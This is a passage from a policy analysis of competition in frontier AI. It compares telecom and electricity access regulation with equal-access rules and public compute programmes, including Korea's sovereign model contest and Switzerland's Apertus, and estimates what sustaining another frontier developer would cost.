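The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, based leasing prices on what an efficient new network would cost, not on what the incumbent had spent on its old one. The parts for lease included the wires to customers' homes, the switches that route calls, the lines between switches, and the incumbent's ordering and billing systems. *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose* (Hausman and Sidak, 2005) concludes that virtually no part of the network was exempt. An entrant could lease everything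 as a package, known as the platform, and sell telephone service without owning any equipment. *Quantifying the benefits of entry into local phone service* (Economides, Seim and Viard, 2008) reports that the package in New York cost about $20 a month per line in early 2001 and $15 by mid-2002.

Leasing removed most of the up-front cost of entry. Suppose wiring a town costs $1,000 for every home the network passes, and one home in ten signs up. An entrant that built its own network would spend $10,000 per customer before sending its first bill. An entrant that leased at New York's lower price would pay $180 a year per customer and could stop paying if the customer left.

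The table gives the official counts from the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008), in millions of lines. Rented lines include resold ones.

| Date | Entrants' rented lines | Their own lines on cable TV networks | Their other own lines | Entrants' share of all lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1999 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.3% |
| December 2001 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 10.3% |
| June 2004 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 17.8% |
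| June 2005 | 24.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 19.1% |
| December 2007 | 17.0 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 18.1% |

Entrants' share quadrupled between the end of 1999 and June 2004, and rented lines made up four-fifths of their growth. Their recorded share peaked a year later, partly because the FCC had just started counting small companies.

In March 2004 a federal appeals court struck down large parts of the leasing rules. The replacement rules, which the Federal Register (2005) summarises, took effect a year later. They ended the duty to lease switches for household and small-business customers, which also ended the cheap platform. Entrants had 12 months to move their existing customers and paid an extra dollar a month per line in the meantime. The FCC reasoned that entrants had already installed many of their own switches and that further leasing would discourage investment.

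Platform leases fell from 17.1 million lines in June 2004 to 5.5 million at the end of 2007. Entrants' overall share held up much better, but the access rules had little to do with that. Cable companies were adding telephone customers over their own wires, and many households were replacing landlines with mobile phones. In 2007 entrants gained about 90,000 lines, yet their share rose from 17.1% to 18.1% because incumbents lost 9 million.

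### Who lasted

The two largest entrants, AT&T and MCI, did not last. They were long-distance companies with famous names and millions of existing customers, and at the end of 2001 they served 85% of the New York households that had left the incumbent. Both stopped taking new local customers after the 2004 ruling. SBC, a large incumbent, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon, another incumbent, bought MCI a few weeks later.

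By April 2001, 17 of about 410 small entrants had closed or filed for bankruptcy, according to O'Reilly's *Essential Guide to Telecommunications*, although most of the others were losing money. *The Role of Differentiation Strategy in Local Telecommunication Entry and Market Evolution* (Greenstein and Mazzeo, 2006) covers 1,119 small and medium-sized cities through the crash. The number with at least one working entrant rose from 393 in 1999 to 802 in 2002, but 572 of them had only one. Cities could support more entrants when the companies offered different services, for example when a local firm served small businesses and a national one served companies with many offices.

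At the end of 2007, 442 entrants were still reporting to the FCC, but cable companies served about 70% of the households that bought from an entrant. The other entrants together had roughly 4% of the country's residential lines.

Customers still gained while the rules lasted. Economides and colleagues studied the bills of several thousand New York households and estimated that the average customer of an entrant was better off by $2.33 a month, or 6% of the bill. Less than half of this gain came from lower prices. AT&T and MCI also introduced new kinds of plan, including unlimited local calls in New York City, which Verizon did not yet offer there. The estimate excludes any effect on investment.

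Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) reviews the Act after thirty years and concludes that "scale won", with much of the old AT&T monopoly back together. It still recommends fair and non-discriminatory access to compute, mainly so that new companies can build AI applications. The history of telephone competition supports that aim fairly well, since many entrants did sell new services over rented lines. It gives much less reason to hope that renters will come to rival the largest companies.

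### The ladder of investment

Regulators expected entrants to rent only temporarily. The British economist Martin Cave developed a theory for European regulators called the "ladder of investment". In this theory, an entrant starts by reselling the incumbent's service. As it gains customers and revenue, it leases fewer parts of the network and installs more of its own equipment, until it owns a complete network.

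Hausman and Sidak, whose article Vodafone commissioned, looked for this pattern among 17 American entrants during 2000. On average, the share of its lines that an entrant owned rose by less than 3 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters. More than half of that rise came from one company, Nextlink, which had merged with another entrant. They also found no support for the ladder in Britain, Canada, Germany or New Zealand.

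The American test is weak on its own because a few quarters is very little time to build a telephone network. The FCC's later counts are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Entrants other than cable companies owned 4.1 million lines in June 2004 and 3.3 million at the end of 2007. Cable companies added 5 million lines over the same period, but they had already wired homes for television and did not need to lease anything.

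Critics of the rules go further and argue that cheap renting stopped entrants from building. In a later chapter, Hausman and Sidak warn that the result could be "regulation forever". The counts after 2004 don't support the critics' argument either. When the cheap platform ended, most of the companies that had depended on it left instead of building. Mergers explain some of the fall in lines owned by entrants, because the FCC reclassified lines that AT&T and MCI had owned in their buyers' territories, but entrants clearly did not rush to build.

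Economists also disagreed about whether sharing discouraged the incumbents from investing, which matters for compute because cloud providers might build fewer data centres in response to an access rule. Hausman and Sidak describe a study that AT&T submitted to the FCC, in which a 1% cut in the platform's price was associated with 2.1 to 2.9% more investment by incumbents. The economist Robert Crandall found that investment later fell most in states that had cut the price. Companies with money at stake paid for much of this research, and I would not rely on either result.

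Europe kept its access rules for longer. From January 2001, EU law required incumbents to lease the wires into customers' homes, and entrants could also rent a complete broadband connection, known as bitstream access. Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014) tested the ladder by checking whether more entrant lines on one rung led to more lines on the next, using half-yearly data from 15 European countries from mid-2002 to mid-2010. They found weak evidence that entrants moved from bitstream access to leasing the bare wires, which requires some equipment of their own, and no evidence that they then moved on to building new networks.

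Some companies did move from leasing networks to building their own. Free, a French internet provider, leased France Télécom's wires in the early 2000s, began laying its own fibre a few years later and opened a mobile network in 2012. It is still one of France's four main operators. So access rules can help a capable entrant become a lasting rival, even if most entrants never do.

In Britain, the incumbent BT agreed in 2005 to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to treat BT's own retail business like any other customer. *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers* finds that prices fell but investment in faster networks lagged behind that in comparable countries. Dozens of independent companies later built fibre networks, and they could run their cables through BT's underground ducts and along its poles, which the regulator had also opened.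 Several of these companies have since run short of money.

The British case is the best telecoms comparison for supporters of an equal-access rule. A company that leases a finished telephone service doesn't have to build a network, while a company with access to ducts still builds its own, at a lower cost. Renting chips is more like using the ducts, because the developer still has to build its own model. But duct access was enough to make some fibre networks worth building, whereas the earlier calculations suggest that cheaper compute would rarely be enough to make a frontier model worth attempting.

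### Electricity: many new producers

For most of the twentieth century, an American utility usually owned the power plants, the transmission lines and the local network in its area. A competitor could build a power plant but could reach customers only if the utility agreed to carry its electricity. A 1978 law made utilities buy power from certain small producers, and a 1992 law made it easier for independent companies to sell wholesale power.

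The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then issued Order 888 in 1996, which required utilities to carry other companies' electricity on the same terms as their own and to separate the staff who ran the transmission lines from those who sold power. FERC still suspected utilities of favouring their own plants, so in 1999 its Order 2000 encouraged them to hand control of the lines to independent regional operators.

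Companies other than utilities increased their share of American electricity generation from about 11% in 1996 to 37% in 2003, according to the US Energy Information Administration. This increase overstates the effect of open access, because several states also pressed utilities to sell their plants. Bushnell and Wolfram (2005) counted over 300 plants that changed owners, with nearly a fifth of national capacity. These sales brought in new producers without adding plants. But independent companies also built much of the roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that opened between 2000 and 2005.

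Many independent power producers built too many plants. Mirant and NRG went bankrupt in 2003 and Calpine in 2005, but most of their plants kept running, either under new owners or under the same company after it had shed some debt. A bankrupt AI developer's best model would not stay useful for as long as a gas plant does, because it would be well behind the frontier within a year.

Entry was also cheap compared with the size of the market. A 500-megawatt gas plant cost around $300 million and added less than 0.1% to national capacity. The builder could buy turbines from General Electric or Siemens and hire an engineering firm to install them. Buyers can't tell one plant's power from another's, so the builder didn't have to make better electricity than its competitors.

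### Would the same conditions hold for compute?

The two American cases suggest four conditions that help an access rule lower concentration. Compute clearly fails to meet two of them and meets the other two only in part.

| Condition | Electricity generation | Local telephone | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access removes most of the cost of entry | Yes, apart from the plant itself | Yes, for companies that only rent | No; developers can already rent, and the rule mostly changes the price |
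| Entrants can buy everything else | Yes | Partly; brands and customers take time | Partly; experienced teams are scarce |
| Rivals don't keep raising the standard | Yes | Yes for voice calls, less so for broadband | No |
| The owner doesn't compete, or someone independent runs the network | Increasingly | No | Varies by provider |

Before the access laws, a new telephone or electricity company could not get access to the network at any price, whereas AI developers can usually rent compute now if they have the money. Cheaper compute could still help them because it takes such a large part of their budgets. If compute makes up 60% of a developer's costs and the rule cuts its price by 25 to 40%, total costs fall by 15 to 24%, and the developer must still pay the rest.

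Access to a whole network did not remove every barrier to entry. Fan and Xiao (2015), in *Competition and subsidies in the deregulated US local telephone industry*, find that substantial entry costs kept some local markets from becoming competitive after the 1996 Act. For a frontier developer, the remaining costs include hiring researchers who have built frontier models before, and it can't order them from a supplier as a power company orders turbines.

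AI differs from electricity most clearly in how much producers compete on quality. A power producer that meets today's standard can keep selling the same product for decades. Frontier developers use cheaper compute to build better models, which raises the sunk cost of staying competitive. Telephone companies faced a milder form of this pressure when customers began to want fast internet connections as well as voice calls. Among the entrants, cable companies with their own wires coped best.

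Compute providers' incentives vary more than telephone companies' did. An incumbent telephone company lost every call that an entrant sold over its leased lines. Google likewise competes with the developers that rent its chips. CoreWeave has no frontier models to protect and wants as many good customers as possible, while Amazon and Microsoft fall somewhere in between. An equal-access rule would therefore do the most good when applied to the providers with the strongest reason to discriminate.

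Lasting competition may also depend on who owns the alternatives. American cable companies could challenge the telephone incumbents because they owned separate networks. In Germany, the telephone incumbent, Deutsche Telekom, also owned most of the cable network until 2000, and at the end of 2003 it still had nearly 89% of the broadband market. Hausman and Sidak treat Germany as a special case, but it is still a reason to care whether the newer cloud companies remain independent of the hyperscalers. A developer who can choose among independent suppliers depends less on how well a regulator polices each one.

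Entrants also couldn't be sure how long an access rule would last. American entrants built their businesses on leasing rules that incumbents fought in court almost from the start and largely defeated after eight years. Hausman and Sidak would have preferred lease prices that rose on a known schedule, to give entrants both a reason and the time to build their own networks. An AI developer signing a five-year contract would also want to know in advance how the rule would change.

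### Where compute is different

The old telephone companies owned almost the only wires into most homes, but no company has that kind of control over AI chips. Nvidia leads, but Google, Amazon and AMD also supply chips for training large models, and dozens of cloud companies rent chips out. A developer that one provider refuses can try another, though it may have to wait or rewrite some software. A refusal therefore does less damage than it did in telephones, so a rule against refusals would achieve less.

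Chips also age much faster than telephone wires. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the AI industry's structure is stable enough to regulate despite rapid technical change. Ownership of the data centres may be that stable, but this would not make prices any easier to regulate.

Suppose a provider buys a chip for $60,000 and plans to recover the money by charging $12,000 a year for five years. Under a rule like the FCC's, the price would depend on the cost of new equipment. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the provider could charge $9,200 in the second year and $4,200 in the fifth. Over the five years, it would collect about $38,000 and lose $22,000. A regulator could avoid this by allowing higher prices at the start, but it would have to predict how quickly chips will improve. The Open Markets Institute's proposal to tie prices to costs would have this problem, but equal-access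 rules that let the provider set the price would not.

The fast ageing of chips does give newcomers one advantage. After five years of 30% annual improvements, a new chip provides 3.7 times as much compute per dollar as an old one, so a newcomer with enough money need not stay behind rivals that started buying earlier. But it would have to replace its chips as often as they do, whereas a gas plant can sell power for decades after a single investment.

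## Would public compute do more?

Public compute could help a developer that is short of money more than an equal-access rule could, because the government pays for the chips instead of only changing the terms of sale. But the programmes running in late 2026 are far too small to produce a frontier developer. Sustaining one more frontier developer would cost roughly $27 billion in the first year, about eight times what South Korea's government plans to put into its own attempt to produce one.

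### Lower prices and free compute

If an equal-access rule cut compute prices by 40%, the developer that spends $200 million a year on research compute could buy what used to cost $333 million. A government could achieve the same by giving the developer computing time worth $133 million at the old price. A university group with no compute budget would gain nothing from the price cut, but it could use all of a grant of computing time.

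Governments provide compute in different ways:

- Some own supercomputers and give researchers and companies time on them.
- Some hand out vouchers for commercial clouds, or pay part of the bill.
- Some pick national developers and give them chips, often with money for data and staff.

Only the last of these is meant to build a particular company. Publicly owned machines and vouchers usually divide a modest amount of compute among hundreds of users.

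In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania propose a "public option" for cloud computing. The government would offer compute at a set price alongside private providers, as public schools coexist with private ones. They suggest it as a complement or an alternative to non-discrimination rules, partly because it would push private providers to keep their prices down. But customers would still have to pay, so a public option would help a poor developer about as much as a price cut does. It would also have to be large to affect the market. Europe's biggest public supercomputer has roughly 0.1% of the world's AI compute.

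### The main programmes

The table converts public machines and programmes to H100-equivalents and compares them with the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The conversions are approximate. The American and second Korean rows show planned capacity, and India's figure is from late 2025.

| Machine or programme | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
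| United States: Horizon | about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| European Union: JUPITER | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| United Kingdom: Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| India: subsidised pool | about 38,000 of several kinds | 30,000–40,000 | 2% |
| Switzerland: Alps | about 10,800 GH200 | 10,800 | 0.6% |
| South Korea: each team left in its contest | about 1,000 Nvidia B200 | 2,300 | 0.1% |
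| South Korea: new frontier project | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin | 40,000–90,000 | 2–5% |

Even these percentages flatter most of the programmes, because many projects share each machine while OpenAI has its chips to itself.

The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing time, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation is now making it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the programme. The money pays for a portal, training and coordination rather than a large new fleet of computers.

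Much of NAIRR's capacity comes from companies. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. At the launch, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software. The National Research Platform runs a separate network for universities and colleges, which gives a sense of the usual scale. It has over 1,400 GPUs across 84 organisations (NRP, 2026). OpenAI had about 1,200 H100-equivalents for every GPU on that network.

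The European Union has a network of "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers and help in using them. By late 2025 it had chosen 19. The largest machine is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany. Companies can apply through a fast track for up to 50,000 GPU hours, equivalent to using about six chips for a year. That much time would cost roughly $137,000 at October's rental price for an H100. It is enough to adapt an open-weight model, but not to train a competitive general-purpose one.

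In 2025 the European Commission proposed building up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. If all five used Blackwell chips, they would have around 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's compute would reach 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it only doubled each year, and the gigafactories would divide their compute among many customers.

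Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million, and a smaller machine in Cambridge. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to around 110,000 H100-equivalents, only about 6% of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

India relies on private cloud companies, which bid to join a national pool, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. In 2025 users paid an average of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour, far below ordinary market prices. The IndiaAI Mission, which also covers data and training, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. The government gave more support to a few chosen developers. It allotted one of them, Sarvam, 4,096 H100s for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 and 105 billion parameters. The models handle Indian languages well but are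 not close to the frontier.

### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to build a home-grown general-purpose model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the government chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. About every six months, judges would eliminate contestants and move their resources to those remaining.

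The state paid for chips, data and recruitment. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the state rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for the first round and divided them among three of the teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news and broadcasts that all the teams could use. It also offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. By comparison, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $1.4 million about every eight days. Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at around $350 million.

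The first round ended in January 2026 and eliminated two companies, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of the planned one (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). NC AI had finished last. The government disqualified Naver because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Naver said it could replace them with its own. According to Kan and colleagues, the government decided only after teams had submitted their models that they had to train even such auxiliary parts themselves.

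The government then ran an extra competition for the empty place, and Motif Technologies won it. Motif had fewer than 30 employees, had raised $17 million and had access to 768 B200s. In July it released Motif 3, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Upstage was ten points behind, and the conglomerates scored lower still. Motif 3 also beat the best American open-weight models of the time. All its compute, including for experiments, would have cost about $15 million at September's prices.

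In August the judges eliminated Motif. Their scoring shows how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026) explains that the international index made up only 25 of the benchmark points, so Motif's score of 47 was worth 11.75. Its ten-point lead over Upstage was therefore worth 2.5 points. In the user tests, Motif got 14.1 points, 5 fewer than the best team.

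Benchmarks can mislead, and a model that people dislike using is a poor choice for a national project. But the testers knew whose model they were trying, which could have favoured famous companies. The experts also graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", on which a 30-person start-up will struggle against LG. The government stopped supporting the team that had come closest to the contest's own target, a result that Kan and colleagues call "baffling".

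Even Motif was well short of that target. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives scores of 61 to 63 for the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a Korean model needed more than 57. Motif reached about 75% of the top score, and Upstage, the best of the three remaining teams, about 59%. Kan and colleagues treat a ten-point gap as a step change, like the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. By that standard, Motif was about one and a half steps behind the leaders and Upstage two and a half.

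A Korean team with 1,000 B200s has about 0.1% of OpenAI's compute, and the contest's goal kept rising as the leading companies released stronger models. Some companies told the ministry that reaching the frontier would take pooled resources rather than a contest. But compute didn't decide the ranking of the Korean teams, since the smallest company had the best benchmark results. At a meeting in November, the developers stressed the need for better data, more efficient training and shared technology as well as more chips, according to 한 (2026), in *韓 독파모 개발사 한자리에…"K-AI 경쟁력 높이려면 기술 협력 필수*.

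### From a contest to a national company

*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the government was questioning its own design. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but the government now also plans a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of public money and matching private investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes the aim as a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. Those models trail the frontier, so even complete success might not add a frontier developer.

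Most of the public money would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) puts the amount at 3.85 trillion won, with another 800 billion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data. The chip budget works out at about $285,000 per chip, nearly five times what Mistral paid for its GPUs earlier in the year. Newer chips cost more, but the budget presumably also covers other equipment, buildings or running costs.

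The government would take shares instead of giving grants, so the public would get part of any profit. It has not decided whether to set up a new company for this. Including private money, the total could reach 16 trillion won (almost $12 billion), according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

The project was to draw on a new national fund (Edaily, *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자*, 2026). On 2 December the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget and cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026). Much of the cut came from moving 11 programmes, such as a child allowance, to other accounts, according to Edaily's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026), so the frontier project may have kept most or all of its money. The ministry planned to choose the recipients in about February (이, *정부, 4.7조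 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, 2026).

*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that some Korean experts doubt the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that companies and public bodies would drop the contest's models once a better Korean one existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest was originally meant to produce a frontier model too, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

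A lesser-known Korean programme may do more to address developers' lack of customers, which chips can't solve. The government has budgeted 250 billion won, about $185 million, for a free public chatbot and AI agents that run on Korean models. Part of the money will rent about 2,000 B200 chips, which officials expect to be enough for 10 million daily users. A developer whose model serves that many people gets usage data and can make a better case to investors.

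### Switzerland's Apertus

In Switzerland, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built a model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which owns the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The government did not hold a contest or choose a company. The three institutions released the model, Apertus, in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*.

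The Apertus team wanted to offer what commercial models do not. Most open-weight developers publish little beyond the finished parameters, but the team also released the training data, the code and a record of how it built the model. In EPFL's *Apertus*, the computer scientist Martin Jaggi calls the model a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive AI model".

Apertus was cheap by the standards of the frontier. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so the larger version needed

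6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A chip like those in Alps can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and typically reaches around 35% of that in training. At that rate, the run would take about 5 million chip-hours and cost around $14 million at October's H100 price. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computation.

Apertus was at least a year behind the leading models when it was released. Its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out in 2024 and did not lead the field even then. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some early users called Apertus "unusable". The supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), announced version 1.5 in July 2026. The update added image input, longer context and step-by-step reasoning (Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*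 (2026)). By September people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times and the gap to its rivals had narrowed, but Ibrahim says weaknesses on key tasks still make it hard for the model to compete.

Apertus gained the ability to reason 22 months after OpenAI's o1 and 18 months after DeepSeek published a recipe, which shows how far behind the project was on methods. More chips might have sped this up, but turning a published recipe into a working system also took engineers. The universities' grant for the wider Swiss AI Initiative was about 20 million francs over four years, roughly a tenth of Meta's reported $250 million offer to a single researcher. The team had many capable academics but could not compete on pay for people who had already built frontier models.

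Apertus's data rules probably hurt its performance less. The team removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when it had copies from before they objected. Fan and colleagues (2025), who included several Apertus researchers, tested the effect of respecting such opt-outs. They found almost no loss in general knowledge, though models trained without major publishers' content did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

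Researchers can check the data Apertus was trained on, and a Swiss hospital or ministry can run the model without relying on a foreign supplier. But a company that wants the most capable model will still buy it from the same few developers.

### What one more frontier developer would cost

Anthropic's accounts are the best basis for an estimate. The company now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. If research still takes 60% of that, as it did in 2025, research compute costs about $24 billion a year. The table adds $2 billion for staff (2,000 people at an average of $1 million each) and $1 billion for data. It leaves out inference, on the assumption that customers would pay for what they use.

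| Level to match | Research compute | Staff and data | Total for one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in 2025 | $4.1 billion | $3 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Anthropic in late 2026 | $24 billion | $3 billion | **$27 billion** |
| OpenAI in 2026 | $30 billion | $3 billion | $33 billion |

The amount in the first row would have been enough to stay at the frontier in 2025, but a government that spends it in 2027 will be two years late. The middle row is the most useful guide, though its total could be too high. Anthropic's sales have grown so quickly that inference may now take a larger share of its compute. If research accounts for only 40% of that compute, the total falls to $19 billion.

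A follower might also need fewer experiments than a leader, though MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending gives little sign of it.

$27 billion is three times the National Science Foundation's yearly budget and 4.4% of the South Korean government's planned spending for 2027. The entire budget of Korea's frontier project, including private money it has yet to raise, would cover about five months of that spending.

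One year of support wouldn't be enough either. Even if growth in the leaders' compute spending slowed to a doubling each year, three years of support would cost $189 billion ($27 billion, then $54 billion, then $108 billion). A successful developer's revenue would cover part of this, and private investors might take over, but an unsuccessful developer would need the full amount until the government stopped funding it.

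Several countries could share the bill, as European states do for the physics laboratory CERN. If six governments split it equally, each would pay $4.5 billion in the first year. They would also have to agree on where to put the data centres, whom to hire and who could use the model first, and any delay would matter because a lead in this field lasts a few months.

Supporting developers who are behind the frontier is much cheaper. For $27 billion, a government could buy the compute for 1,800 models like Motif 3. At that rate, a few hundred million dollars could probably sustain several competent developers. Their models would be real alternatives for users who don't need the best one.

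### Objections to public compute

Vouchers could enrich the cloud providers whose power the policy is meant to reduce, and in a shortage they might do little else. Suppose providers have 100,000 chips, all rented out at $2.50 an hour, which brings in $2.19 billion a year. A government hands out $200 million in vouchers for the year. If nobody can add chips and other customers keep their budgets, the price rises by 9%, to about $2.73. Providers collect the whole $200 million, and the voucher holders get their 8% of the chips from customers who can no longer afford them.

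The effect is weaker when providers have spare chips or time to build. A government can also spread its purchases among smaller suppliers, as India has tried to do, or sign long contracts that pay for new capacity. With its strong credit rating, it could take a five-year lease from a newer cloud company and rent the chips to start-ups for a few months at a time, though it would lose money if demand fell.

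A government that owns its machines avoids the cloud provider's margin but still pays Nvidia's. Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia backs national AI projects partly because it would otherwise depend on a few very large customers, most of which are designing their own chips. In Korea's contest, the state rented its first chips from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, which therefore earned money by supplying their rivals.

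Officials may also choose badly. They may have done so with Motif, which Kan and colleagues say might now have to leave Korea to find capital. Politics also intrudes more as the sums grow. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, accuses the government of seeking 4 trillion won for its frontier project based on a three-page document, and suspects that it wants to create jobs for political allies (송 (2026), in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that his ministry had handed over every official record. He said it had switched to an open call and to buying shares because giving 10,000 chips to the contest's winners might look like favouritism.

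Private investors make expensive mistakes too, but they lose their own money, and other investors can back a company they rejected. A government can copy some of this by funding several teams, publishing the scoring rules before anyone submits a model, and hiding developers' names from testers. It could also let a rejected team keep some computing time, which would have cost Korea little. Renting Motif's 768 B200 chips for a year would cost less than the roughly $45 million that the same number of newer GB300s would cost at the one-year price.

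Finally, public compute could concentrate power in the state. A government that owns the chips, or shares in the developer, can reward companies that please it and cut off those that do not. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger for research grants. It would be a weaker safeguard for a $27 billion national developer, because any government would probably want to influence a project that large. Academic programmes like NAIRR give officials much less leverage, since no single project matters much to them.

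### The two remedies compared

| | Equal-access rule | Public compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of compute | Up to 40% lower for small customers | Free or subsidised for chosen users |
| Capital | No new money, though supply guarantees may reassure investors | Replaces money for chips; buying shares can add more |
| Talent | Little effect | Little effect unless it also pays salaries |
| Data | No effect | None from chips alone, but governments can buy and share data |
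| Likely users | Anyone who rents from a cloud provider | Academics, start-ups and a few national developers |
| Cost to the public | Regulators and lawsuits | From millions to tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Speed | Slow to pass, then fairly quick | Months for vouchers, around two years for a new supercomputer |
| Expected change in frontier developers over three years | +0.07 | About 0 for existing programmes; perhaps +0.2 at $27 billion a year and rising |

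The last figure is a judgement, like the earlier estimate for the rule. It assumes a 25% chance that a well-run national developer with a frontier budget would reach the frontier, and a 75% chance that it would then add to the number of leaders rather than replace one (0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19). The 25% is low because Meta and SpaceXAI already have the compute and have not reached the frontier. Korea's project has less than half the money for one year and a more modest goal. With a 5% chance of reaching the frontier, it would add about 0.04.

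On these numbers, the rule is much better value than public compute if the only aim is another frontier developer, because its gain costs taxpayers very little. But neither is likely to produce one. The case for public compute is stronger for academics and small developers, who need chips they can't afford at any price.

The two remedies would work better together for anyone who buys compute with public money. To match a leader that spends $5 billion at a 40% discount, the developer with $200 million would need another $8.1 billion at its own price. If a rule let it buy at the leader's price, it would need another $4.8 billion. Vouchers could also replace the free credits that Ramzanali's sample bill would ban, so that start-ups didn't lose more from the ban than they gained from lower prices. The bill would need an exemption for gifts to public programmes, since its ban might otherwise cover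 the credits that Microsoft gives to NAIRR's users.

A government that still wanted a frontier developer could limit its losses by paying in stages. It might give ten teams $15 million each, roughly what Motif 3 cost, and then give the best three $300 million each. The two stages would cost about $1 billion, or 4% of one year at the frontier. After that, it would fund only teams that had come within a few months of the leaders.

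## Would more frontier developers mean less concentrated power?

A sixth frontier developer would slightly weaken the others' power over prices, what customers may do with AI, and who gets new capabilities first. It would do little to reduce the power of cloud providers, chip makers or the American government, which could pressure six developers almost as easily as five. Developers behind the frontier could disperse more power by giving users an alternative, unless a lead of a few months proves decisive.

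### Four kinds of power

A frontier developer can set prices, decide what its models will and won't do, influence politics, and use its strongest systems before anyone else has them. The table gives a rough measure of each power for different numbers of equally strong developers.

| Kind of power | Rough measure | 5 developers | 6 developers | 10 developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | Price above the cost of serving a customer | 25% | 20% | 11% |
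| Rules for use | Chance that every developer refuses a particular use | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Politics | Profit before research costs, as a share of sales | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Early use | Average lead of the first developer over the second | 2.0 months | 1.7 months | 1.1 months |

The rows for prices and politics use Sutton's standard example, in which each of *N* firms keeps 1/*N* of its sales before paying for research. The row for rules assumes each developer refuses half the time, independently of the others. The last row assumes each developer is equally likely to reach a new capability at any point in the same year, which gives an average lead of 12 ÷ (*N* + 1) months.

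On these figures, a sixth developer would cut prices by 4%, and ten developers would cut them by 11%. The first few competitors matter most. Counted by capability, there are three developers today, and a fourth would also cut prices by 11%. Bresnahan and Reiss found a similar pattern among dentists, plumbers and other businesses in isolated American towns in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991). The second and third competitors made most of the difference, and later ones made very little.

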